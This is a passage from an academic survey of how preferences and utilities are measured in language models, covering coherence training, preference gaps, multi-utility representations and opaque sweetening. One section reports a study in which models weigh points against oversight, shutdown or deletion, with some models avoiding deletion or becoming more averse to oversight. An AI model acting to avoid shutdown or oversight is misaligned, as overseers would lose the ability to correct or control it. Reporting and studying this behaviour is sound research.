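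The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, or may have thought that better writing would hardly affect their chance of winning. Either way, even a strong preference would give them little reason to work harder. However, the models did respond to some consequences, because they wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause. Safety training could produce that response even if the models didn't believe in the competition, since developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects. The experiment therefore can't fully separate weak motivation from disbelief. It also can't rule out a small effect, of up to about three or four percentage points.

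Fitted utilities sometimes predict what a model says outside the paired questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. So far, the utilities have predicted other choices and recommendations better than they have predicted effort.

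A good fit therefore justifies predicting how the same model will answer further questions of the same form about the same kinds of outcome. The measured accuracy of those predictions depends on which pairs of outcomes the observer held out for testing. It is easy to predict that a model will choose a cure for a disease over a kayak, so a test full of such pairs will give a high score even if the utility function poorly predicts choices between outcomes the model values about equally. Predictions about lotteries need a separate test with lotteries, and exchange rates need evidence that the differences between utilities stay the same when the question changes. To find out whether a preference for some outcome will affect how an assistant does its job, a developer has to observe the assistant doing that job.

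### Training a model to be coherent

In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes training models for coherence, which the work discussed so far only measures. He relies on representation theorems for finite sets of choices, whose axioms a program can check using only the model's answers. A developer could generate thousands of artificial choice problems, measure how badly the answers violate the axioms, and add that number to the training loss, without anyone having to specify the correct answers.

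One of Andrews's penalties uses budgets. Suppose the assistant has 10 credits to divide between hours of debugging and hours of translation. When debugging costs 2 credits an hour and translation 1, it buys 4 hours of debugging and 2 of translation. When the prices are swapped, it buys 2 hours of debugging and 4 of translation. Each time it spends all 10 credits, although the other bundle would have cost only 8. The first choice implies that it prefers the first bundle, since it could have afforded the second, and the second choice implies the opposite. No utility function that always increases with hours of either service can explain both choices.

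To measure the size of the contradiction, the program shrinks the budgets until it disappears. Here that happens at 80% of the original budget, so the consistency index is 0.8 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat guarantees that choices free of such contradictions fit some increasing utility function. (The index can miss a contradiction when a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews shows that random prices avoid this.)

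Andrews describes similar penalties for inconsistency in beliefs, and in beliefs and preferences together. If a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance, a bettor can place bets against it that make money whatever the weather, and the guaranteed profit serves as the penalty. He also recommends wording the same problem in several ways and penalizing a model if its answer changes with the wording.

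The proposal is untested, since Andrews reports no training run. To teach a model anything, the problems would have to be fairly hard. He notes that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, already averaged above 0.997 on the consistency index in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Andrews also calls the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding on emergence contested, citing Ajayi and colleagues' results.

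Even a penalty of zero would not determine the model's preferences. An assistant that spent every credit on debugging would be consistent and incur no penalty. The same would be true if it spent every credit on translation or, if that were on offer, on deleting users' files. The axioms restrict only how choices fit together, so whatever else goes into training would settle which coherent preferences the model ends up with. Developers can choose those preferences deliberately. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards several preset attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets, but they first had to write down the utility function they wanted.

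## Telling a missing preference from indifference and from noise

Suppose an observer asks the assistant 100 times to choose between debugging and translating, and it picks each job 50 times. A random utility model would give the jobs equal utilities, but at least three kinds of assistant could produce this result. An indifferent assistant values the two jobs exactly equally and picks at random. An assistant with a preference gap doesn't rank them, even as equal, and picks at random because it has to answer. A noisy assistant has complete preferences that put the jobs close together, and which one looks better varies randomly from one choice to the next.

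These assistants would react differently if the observer made one job slightly better. The indifferent assistant would always choose the improved job, because even a tiny bonus breaks a tie. The noisy assistant would choose it only slightly more often, and the assistant with a missing preference might not change its choices at all.

### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use this difference to argue that people have preference gaps, and an observer can turn it into an experiment with three steps:

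1. Find two options, A and B, that the assistant chooses about equally often, whichever comes first in the question.
2. Add a small bonus to A, and check that the assistant reliably chooses the improved version, A+, over A.
3. Offer A+ against B.

Suppose the assistant prefers A+ to A. If it is indifferent between A and B, transitivity requires it to prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than something exactly as good as B. If it has no ranking of A and B, no axiom requires this, and it may have no ranking of A+ and B either. So if the assistant reliably chooses A+ over A but not over B, either it is not indifferent between A and B or its preferences are not transitive.

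Noise complicates the third step. Suppose the bonus is extra computing time, and each minute adds 0.1 to the noisy assistant's utility on the logistic scale. These invented figures show how often each assistant would choose debugging with the bonus over translating without one:

| Extra computing time | Indifferent | Preference gap | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 100% | 50% | 52% |
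| 10 minutes | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| 60 minutes | 100% | 100% | almost 100% |

With a one-minute bonus, the noisy assistant is hard to distinguish from the one with a gap, because the observer would need roughly 3,000 answers to tell 52% from 50% with any reliability. Step 2 may not expose the noise either. Whatever makes debugging look attractive on a given occasion probably makes debugging with a bonus look attractive too, so that part of the noise cancels when the assistant compares A+ with A. The assistant could then choose A+ over A every time and still split almost evenly between A+ and B.

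As the bonus increases, the noisy assistant's rate climbs steadily, while the rate of the assistant with a gap stays flat until the bonus outweighs everything in favour of translating. With a ten-minute bonus, 100 answers are enough to distinguish 73% from 50%. The observer should also try the bonus on translating. If neither job wins even when given a 30-minute bonus, a wide range of improvements does not settle the choice, which is hard to explain with one fixed utility for each job.

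The test can miss a gap, though. If the assistant settles hard comparisons by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, it will choose the same job every time and the observer will stop at step 1. Gaps would be much easier to detect if developers had trained the assistant to choose at random when it reached one.

### What forced choices do to preference data

A questionnaire that accepts only "A" or "B" hides missing preferences because neither answer can indicate one. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences directly only if the observer already assumes that the preferences are complete. Without that assumption, the assistant's choice of A shows at most that it doesn't prefer B.

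People who rate chatbot replies usually face forced choices too. Developers show them two replies, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the raters' choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what happens when a rater can't rank the replies but has to pick one.

Their rater has two utility functions. One might score how helpful a reply is and the other how cautious it is. When both functions favour the same reply, she chooses it. When they conflict, she combines them using a weight, which varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. Let t be the average weight on the first function and τ its standard deviation. If reply x is better than reply y by Δ₁ on the first function and Δ₂ on the second (a negative number means that x is worse), then

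P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ((tΔ₁ + (1−t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)).

For example, suppose t = 0.5, τ = 0.1, and x is better by 2 on helpfulness but worse by 1.5 on caution. Its weighted advantage is 0.25 and the denominator is 0.35, so the rater chooses x about 76% of the time. If x is instead better by 0.3 on helpfulness and by 0.2 on caution, the weighted advantage is still 0.25, but the denominator falls to 0.01 and she chooses x every time.

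A system that assumes she has one utility function will see her contradict herself about one time in four on the first pair and conclude that she makes mistakes. She has made none, because neither reply was better by both of her standards. The system's conclusion can affect whether it leaves decisions to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model, a system with no uncertainty about a person's utilities never does best by deferring to her if she appears error-prone. If she is rational and can report that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is again at least as good as acting alone.

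The proof by Benavoli and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the usual way of collecting preference data is "flawed from the start", because the harmful result also depends on the system being certain of the rater's utilities. A system that remains uncertain may still defer. The varying weight is an assumption about how people settle hard choices, although Benavoli and colleagues cite other mechanisms with the same effect.

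Their formula also reveals a weakness in the small-improvement test. A bonus that raises both utilities by the same amount increases the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. Suppose debugging beats translating by 1 on one function and loses by 1 on the other. The assistant chooses debugging 50% of the time without a bonus and 84% of the time when the bonus adds 0.2 to both functions. Its rate climbs smoothly, like the noisy assistant's, even though the two functions still rank the jobs differently. So a rising curve doesn't rule out a gap, though a flat one is good evidence of it. An observer could look for more noise in pairs where the considerations conflict, but it is simpler to give the assistant another way to answer.

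### Letting people decline, defer or toss a coin

The easiest change is to add an answer such as "I can't rank these". But people may give this answer either because each option is better in some way or because the difference is too small to notice. Benavoli and colleagues model the second case with a threshold, below which a person declines to choose. If she has to choose anyway, she sometimes picks the worse option. If the threshold is 1, the noise in each utility is the same size, and the true difference is 0.5, she would be wrong about 36% of the time.

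The small improvement also helps distinguish conflicting considerations from an inability to notice small differences. A person who can't notice small differences will also decline to choose between A+ and A, while a person whose considerations conflict will take A+ over A at once and decline only when B is one of the options.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants could leave their choice to chance. They could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn A held 100 red balls in the first decision, 95 red and 5 black in the second, and so on until it held only black balls in the 21st. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio that never changed. In each decision, participants could choose an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair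 random device chose for them.

A participant who treats Urn B as equivalent to some definite chance of winning should tick the indifference box at most once, because each decision slightly improves one of the urns compared with the last. Someone who values Urn B like a 50% chance, for instance, is indifferent only when Urn A holds 50 balls of the winning colour, and should prefer one of the urns when it holds five more or five fewer. About half of the participants ticked the box several times. The true share with preference gaps may be higher, because someone with a gap could pick an urn instead of ticking the box.

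Cettolin and Riedl then replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, and hardly anyone ticked the box more than once. Carelessness and an inability to notice differences of five balls are therefore unlikely explanations, since either would have led participants to tick the box repeatedly in both versions.

But someone with complete preferences could also strictly prefer the coin toss, because it halves their exposure to the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl therefore added an experiment to the published version of their work, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, to separate incomplete preferences from complete ones of this kind. The problem is general. Adeney notes in *Motivating Mixtures* that participants often prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one, and that earlier experiments couldn't distinguish between the theories proposed to explain this. So preferring the coin toss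 is not enough to show that someone's preferences are incomplete.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) estimated each participant's preferences from all their choices and paid according to that estimate instead of any single choice. In a study of gambles over uncertain events, 39% of participants expressed incomplete preferences, and Nielsen and Rigotti present evidence that this was distinct from indifference. The level of incompleteness was about the same when people were certain of their beliefs and when the odds were objective, which suggests that most of it came from imprecise tastes. That fits poorly with Cettolin and Riedl's control, where repeated use of the coin toss almost vanished once the odds were known, perhaps because comparing a single lottery with a sure payment is too easy to produce much incompleteness.

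Experimenters can also let people postpone a choice for a small fee. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option will do. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people do this in choices involving lotteries and found preferences "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl point out that this interpretation requires a further assumption. People may pay to wait because they value keeping their options open. Someone with complete preferences could also pay if they expect to learn something useful before choosing.

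*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer. Among those who deferred, most departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. There was also some evidence that people who had to choose learned their own preferences as they went along. An experimenter who counted only their early reversals would therefore overstate the number of lasting gaps in their preferences.

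An observer could let the assistant defer during the lottery procedure for measuring utility. Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a design like this for people in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*. It gives them lists of lottery choices, lets them defer some, and records a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the assistant chooses translating for certain whenever the chance of A+ is below 60%, chooses the lottery whenever the chance is above 80%, and defers in between. With u(A+) = 1 and u(W) = 0, the observer would record its utility for translating as the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

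Language models complicate these designs. A developer may have trained a model to avoid taking sides, so that it declines to rank options it would rank in practice, or trained it to always give an answer. Deferring must also take away something that affects the model's choices. For example, if the assistant reliably chooses a job with one extra minute of computing time over the same job without it, the observer can take away that minute when the assistant defers.

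### When a reversal is more than noise

People often reverse their choices when they face the same question again. A complete ranking with some random error would produce such reversals, though Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often treat them as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. Cailloux and Destercke (2017) argue in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* that systematic reversals are better evidence, because random error should not favour one answer whenever the question takes a certain form.

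The psychologist Amos Tversky and colleagues asked people to compare two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When 104 participants chose directly, 48% picked the full clean-up. Another 170 participants instead named the cost at which the two programmes would be equally good, and only 12% of them gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Noise around a single ranking can't easily explain a difference of 36 percentage points between the methods.

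Cailloux and Destercke count this as incompleteness because they define a preference as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant details change. On that definition, a language model lacks a preference wherever the form of the question decides its answer, as with the flights and apartments that Ford and colleagues asked about. But someone could also describe the people in the beach study as having a complete ranking under each method. The small-improvement test requires, more specifically, that a pair stay unranked after one option gets better.

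### Testing transitivity when the answers vary

Researchers have to restate an axiom in terms of probabilities to test it on a system whose answers vary. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) restates transitivity in two ways.

Under weak stochastic transitivity, the majority choices must not conflict. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time. Their other version, the mixture model, supposes that the system draws a complete, transitive ranking at random before each answer. The rates must then satisfy

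P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

In the earlier example, the assistant chose debugging over translating 73% of the time, translating over summarising 62% and debugging over summarising 40%. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity but satisfies the mixture model, because 0.73 + 0.62 − 0.40 is 0.95, which is below the model's limit of 1. Each answer could therefore come from a transitive ranking, in which case the assistant would resemble Benavoli and colleagues' rater, who applies a different weight each time.

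Song and colleagues gave ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models five sets of gambles from experiments on people. They presented every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices. In 600 statistical comparisons, they tested each version of transitivity against a model that allowed any choice rates. Only 11 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model. All 11 came from models with chat or instruction training, and seven from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. Six occurred when odds were written as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so the wording probably mattered.

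These results support transitivity, but they provide little evidence about completeness. A system that answered every question by tossing a coin would choose each option about 50% of the time, and those rates easily satisfy the mixture model. The rates of a system with a gap between every pair of gambles would satisfy it too, so both systems would look transitive.

The format also removed answers that might have indicated a missing preference. Song and colleagues restricted every model to a single token naming a gamble because some untuned models had produced unusable text. Before this change, one model had written that it chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then "I choose neither" and "I can't choose", which Song and colleagues call a hallucination. This output is poor evidence of a missing preference, because an untuned model can continue a text in every plausible direction. The evidence would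 be stronger if a model consistently answered only "I can't choose" for particular pairs.

### Trading points against threats

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested for preferences by setting a reward against a penalty. They asked eight models to choose 1, 2 or 3, gave them that many points, and told them to maximise their points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, with a severity from 0 to 10. Five versions of the test each used a different penalty: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or deletion. A sixth version had no penalty, but choosing 2 earned the model free time. They asked each question 50 times at every level of severity.

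Severity had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3 in 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions. Mikaelson and colleagues then sorted the combinations by the size and smoothness of the change. They classed one as adaptive, with a large and gradual response, and four as threshold-based, with a clear switch. Of the rest, 17 showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. They count the adaptive and threshold-based combinations as meaningful coherence, and conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

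In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's choices didn't vary with severity at all. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved this way in all six versions. A model that always takes the points may be indifferent to the penalties, may rank the points above all of them, or may just be following the instruction to maximise points. None of these explanations involves noise or a missing preference, and the second describes an agent with coherent preferences.

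The weak category probably contains a lot of noise. A trade-off counted as gradual or as a clear switch only if the model's rate never moved in the wrong direction between neighbouring levels. With 50 answers at each level, a true fall from 90% to 88% would look like a rise about three times in ten. GPT-4o's choices ranged from always taking the points to never taking them as the chance of deletion grew, but this counted as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular. A random utility model predicts some irregularity of this kind, so the count of 5 out of 48 combinations may understate how many involved a real trade-off.

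The clearest switches involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points only when there was no chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them up to level 4 and refused from level 5, where the chance reached about 50%. Opus 4.1 ignored most of the other penalties, which Mikaelson and colleagues interpret as a sign of a specialised trigger rather than an integrated set of preferences. But an agent can coherently care about one thing and not about another. To show incoherence, they would have to compare the penalties with each other and find a cycle, or find that the ranking changed with irrelevant wording. Their single adaptive case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities, is also open to doubt because the prompt described the severity scale in terms of shutdown time.

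Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided the penalties only to earn more points later. They repeated the game but told the models it was the final round, which should have weakened that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which they take as partial support for the strategic explanation. But its slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they used 10 answers per level instead of 50. The smaller sample alone could explain the lost significance.

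The recorded answers could also help separate preference from noise. In the five penalty versions, choosing 1 avoids the penalty just as choosing 2 does, but earns fewer points. A model trading points against the penalty should therefore never choose 1. The analysis combined the two answers, so it can't show how often models chose 1.

None of the versions could identify a missing preference, because the models had to answer with a digit and the reward for choosing 3 never changed. An experimenter could find a severity at which a model takes the 3 points about half the time, then raise the reward to 4, 6 and 10 points. A steady rise in how often the model takes the points would suggest noise around a settled trade-off. If the rate stayed near half over a wide range of rewards, while the model always chose 4 points over 3 when the penalty was the same, a missing preference would be the better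 explanation.

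## Representing choice when some options cannot be ranked

Suppose the small-improvement test shows that the assistant reliably chooses debugging with a bonus (A+) over plain debugging (A), but ranks neither of them against translating (B). No single utility function can represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so every pair of options gets a ranking. An observer can use one function and accept some false rankings, or use several functions at once.

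### One function that respects every preference

The mathematician Robert Aumann thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not need it. There is still one utility function, but it has to meet a weaker requirement:

- if X ≻ Y, then EU(X) > EU(Y);
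- if X ~ Y, then EU(X) = EU(Y).

These implications also hold in reverse in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but not here. If the observer sets u(B) = 0.5, u(A) = 0.5 and u(A+) = 0.7, the function respects the assistant's preference for A+ over A, but it also puts A+ above B and makes A and B equal. Setting u(B) = 0.75, u(A) = 0.25 and u(A+) = 0.45 respects the same preference but puts B above A+. Someone who saw only the first function couldn't tell whether the assistant prefers A+ to B or doesn't rank them.

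Such a function is still a sensible guide to action, because if the assistant always took the available option with the highest value, it would never pick an option while preferring another available one. But we cannot infer the assistant's preferences from the function.

### A set of utility functions

A multi-utility representation keeps the missing information by using a set U of utility functions. The rule is unanimity:

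X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every function in U.

The assistant strictly prefers X to Y if every utility function gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y, and at least one gives X a higher one. If one function gives X the higher expected utility and another gives Y the higher, the assistant does not rank them.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved the central theorem for lotteries in 2004. With a finite list of outcomes, preferences have a representation of this kind if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

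1. Reflexivity. X ≽ X for every lottery X.
2. Transitivity, as before.
3. Independence, as before, but for weak preference and with the implication running both ways.
4. Continuity. If pX + (1−p)Y ≽ Z for every p above 0, however small, then Y ≽ Z.

This continuity condition allows a case that von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules out. Suppose X and Y tie on one function, X scores higher on the other, and Y scores higher than Z on both. The assistant then prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But mixing even a tiny chance of Z into X makes the mixture score lower than Y on the first function, so the assistant prefers no mixture of X and Z to Y.

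For the assistant, take two functions:

| | B | A | A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The functions u₁ and u₂ might reflect two things that training rewarded, such as working code and clear writing. A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so the assistant prefers A+. A and A+ both score higher than B on u₁ but lower on u₂, so the assistant ranks neither against B. The bonus would have to be five times as large for debugging to match translating on u₂.

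The assistant can still rank many lotteries. An even chance of A+ or B has an expected utility of 0.6 on both functions, while an even chance of A or B has 0.5 on both, so the assistant prefers the first. It also prefers the first to any lottery that gives A with a probability between 40% and 60% and B otherwise. Outside that range, the two functions disagree about which lottery has the higher expected utility, so the assistant does not rank them.

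The assistant even prefers some lotteries between A+ and B to a guaranteed A. A lottery that gives A+ with probability p and B otherwise has an expected value of 1.2p on u₁ and 1 − 0.8p on u₂, while A has a value of 1 on u₁ and 0 on u₂. The assistant prefers the lottery when p is at least 5/6, or about 83%, because the lottery's value is then at least as high as A's on u₁ and higher on u₂. Similarly, it prefers a guaranteed A+ to a lottery between A and B if the chance of B is at most 20%.

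An observer who lets the assistant decline to choose could find these two limits by experiment and calculate the utility functions from them. With u₁(B) = 0 and u₁(A) = 1, if the assistant stops declining the first comparison at p = 5/6, then 5/6 × u₁(A+) = 1, so u₁(A+) = 1.2. With u₂(A) = 0 and u₂(B) = 1, the 20% limit gives u₂(A+) = 0.2.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. The scale and zero point of each function are arbitrary, as they are for a single utility function. The observer can also add the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set, because a lottery that is ahead on both functions is also ahead on their average. The preferences determine the collection of functions obtained by multiplying members of the set by non-negative numbers, adding the results and adding any constant, along with the limits of such functions. Two sets represent the same preferences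 exactly when they generate the same collection.

So the set contains no exchange rate between its functions. Multiplying u₁ by 1,000 doesn't make debugging more important, and nothing in the set shows which function deserves more weight. A model that gives each function a probability adds that information. (Sets of probabilities can play the same role when an agent's beliefs are incomplete.)

A committee that acts only when all its members agree has preferences of this form. The company board from the earlier example decides by majority, so its preferences can form a cycle, which no set of functions under the unanimity rule can represent. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a representation for preferences that satisfy independence but may violate completeness, transitivity and continuity. The representation resembles earlier "coalitional"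 models, in which X ≽ Y if every member of at least one coalition ranks X at least as high as Y. On the board, any two directors form a coalition.

### Why the axioms are enough

The proof is mostly geometry. It represents each lottery as a list of probabilities for B, A and A+, and subtracts one list from another. For instance, replacing A with A+ gives the difference (0, −1, +1), because all the probability moves from A to A+.

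Independence makes the ranking of two lotteries depend only on the direction of this difference. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the difference but does not change the ranking. Any two pairs of lotteries with the same difference must also have the same ranking.

Now collect the differences for every pair in which the assistant weakly prefers the first lottery to the second, and include every positive multiple of them. Transitivity and independence together imply that adding two members of this collection gives another member. As Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, explain, the result is a convex cone, which in this example is a wedge with its point at zero. The assistant's two borderline comparisons form its edges:

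- getting A+ with probability 5/6 and B otherwise, instead of A, has the direction (0.2, −1.2, 1);
- getting A+ instead of A with probability 80% and B otherwise has the direction (−0.2, −0.8, 1).

Adding them gives (0, −2, 2), which points in the same direction as the change from A to A+. The preference for A+ over A therefore follows from the two borderline preferences.

Continuity guarantees that the cone includes its own edges. For any difference outside such a cone, a flat surface through zero has the cone on one side and that difference on the other. This surface corresponds to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and expected utility rises on one side of the surface and falls on the other. So whenever the assistant does not weakly prefer X to Y, some function respects all of its preferences and still gives X a lower expected utility than Y. A set containing every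 function that respects the preferences therefore produces no false rankings. In the example, u₁ and u₂ are enough, because each is constant along one edge of the wedge.

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, notes that with a finite number of alternatives the cone has flat sides and always includes its edges, so linear programming can be applied to it. The same holds for a cone built from a finite number of recorded comparisons between lotteries. A computer could check whether a further preference follows from the recorded ones before the observer asks about it.

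Infinite lists of outcomes are harder to handle. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, prove that this form of continuity is enough when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but that in every space with uncountably many dimensions it is not enough for some preferences. Aumann met a related difficulty and reported in a correction to his own paper (Aumann, 1964) that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. An observer can avoid these problems by fixing a finite list of outcomes in advance.

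### Opaque sweetening

The unanimity rule has some disputed consequences for gambles. The philosopher Caspar Hare described the best-known one in 2010. Let B+ be translating with the same bonus, worth 0.2 on u₁ and 1.2 on u₂. Before a fair coin lands, the assistant must choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 on both functions, and the plain one has 0.5 on both, so the assistant should prefer the sweetened gamble. But if the coin lands heads, the sweetened gamble gives B+ and the plain one gives A. If it lands tails, they give A+ and B. The assistant doesn't rank either pair, so it knows before the toss that it will not prefer the job it gets from the sweetened gamble to the job the plain one would have given it.

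Hare leaned towards prospectism, which gives the same result as the unanimity rule in this case. *Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto, 2016) defines the theory using coherent completions, which are utility functions that respect all the agent's preferences and fill in the gaps. An agent may choose an option if, on at least one completion, no other option has higher utility. Every completion ranks A+ above A and B+ above B, so the sweetened gamble has higher utility on every completion.

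Bales, Cohen and Handfield disagree in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They defend a principle called Competitiveness, which permits an agent to perform an action if, however the world turns out, its consequences are no worse than those of the alternatives. The plain gamble meets this condition, so the assistant may take it. The assistant may still prefer the sweetened gamble, but it doesn't have to.

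One argument for this permission is that the assistant would have no preference between the two results if it saw how the coin landed, so it seems strange to demand one beforehand. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people can't always defer to the preferences they would have if they were better informed. For example, one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. An agent who hasn't seen the coin should be indifferent between these gambles, even though it would not be indifferent if it had seen the coin.

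They also offer a direct argument for the sweetened gamble. Suppose a third gamble gives B on heads and A on tails, with no bonus. The sweetened gamble is better than this one whichever way the coin lands. The third gamble differs from the plain one only in which side of the coin gives A and which gives B. If the assistant is indifferent between those two, transitivity requires it to prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

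That indifference is what the other side would question, since A and B are unranked. Francis and Gustafsson derive it from swaps that involve no gap. W, the session that ends with no job done, is worse than both jobs in every respect. They assume that an agent doesn't care which of two equally likely states brings A and which brings W, and likewise for B and W. With three equally likely states, this gives:

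| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | W |
| G₂ | W | B | A |
| G₃ | B | W | A |
| G₄ | B | A | W |

Each gamble differs from the one before by swapping W with a single job, so by the sure-thing principle the assistant is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These two have the same result in state 3, so by the sure-thing principle the assistant can ignore that state, which leaves only a swap of A and B.

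The argument is persuasive for anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle, which people with Allais's preferences do not. Someone could also deny that the assistant should be indifferent even to swaps with W, but would then have to give up most ordinary reasoning with probabilities.

The two sides also disagree about another case. Bales and colleagues consider an agent choosing between A+ for certain and a gamble that gives A in one state and B in the other. They think the agent must take A+, because it is better in the first state and no worse in the second. If the states are equally likely, A+ is worth 1.2 and 0.2 on u₁ and u₂, and the gamble is worth 0.5 on each, so a representation by these functions leaves the two options unranked. Bales and colleagues suggest a stronger principle to explain their verdict, but their main argument relies only on the weaker one.

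Francis and Gustafsson show that a closely related principle produces cycles. It tells an agent to prefer a gamble that is better in some state and not worse in any:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A+ | B | A |
| H₂ | A | A+ | B |
| H₃ | B | A | A+ |

H₁ is better than H₂ in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two states, so the principle favours H₁ over H₂. It likewise favours H₂ over H₃ and H₃ over H₁. Under the unanimity rule, however, the assistant is indifferent among the three gambles because they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

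A modeller needs to know what the representation predicts, but doesn't have to settle what rationality requires. If the assistant understands the odds, any set of functions that puts A+ above A and B+ above B predicts that it will prefer the sweetened gamble. If the assistant reliably chose each job with its bonus over the same job without it, but took the plain gamble about half the time, that would be strong evidence against the representation.

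### When a lottery is better than each of its outcomes

In opaque sweetening, at least one possible result of the sweetened gamble is better than one possible result of the plain gamble, since A+ is better than A. Sets of utility functions can also favour a lottery when there is no such pair. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses an example with apples and oranges, which works with slightly smaller numbers too. A consumer always wants more of each fruit but has no settled rate of exchange between them. In the set of functions that represents their preferences, the value of an orange ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and an apple is worth 1 minus the value of an orange:

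| Value of an orange | +3 oranges, −1 apple | −1 orange, +3 apples | Even chance of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |

Making no trade is worth 0 on every utility function. The consumer doesn't rank either trade against making no trade, because each is a loss on some functions and a gain on others. But a gamble with an even chance of each trade is worth 1 on every function, so the consumer prefers the gamble to making no trade.

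Lederman's axiom of Negative Dominance forbids this. It requires that an agent who prefers lottery X to lottery Y also prefer some possible outcome of X to some possible outcome of Y. The consumer will get the result of one trade, and they prefer neither result to what they already have. The axiom is hardly controversial for complete preferences, where it means only that X cannot be better than Y if every outcome of Y is at least as good as every outcome of X.

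The conflict is with independence itself, so it arises even without sets of functions. Suppose the consumer is indifferent between no trade and an even chance of winning or losing 2 oranges, and likewise for apples. By independence, they are also indifferent between no trade and a lottery with four equally likely results: +2 oranges, −2 oranges, +2 apples and −2 apples. Adding 2 apples to the result that loses oranges, and 2 oranges to the result that loses apples, makes the lottery better than no trade.

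Two of the four results now include 2 extra apples, one with no change in oranges and the other with a loss of 2 oranges. The consumer finds an even chance of these two results as good as gaining 2 apples and losing 1 orange. Likewise, they find an even chance of the other two as good as gaining 2 oranges and losing 1 apple. Independence lets us replace each pair of results with the equally good trade, so the consumer must prefer an even chance of the two trades to no trade, though they may not rank either trade against no trade. Lederman shows that the conflict remains if the consumer accepts some trades between the fruits or dislikes risk.

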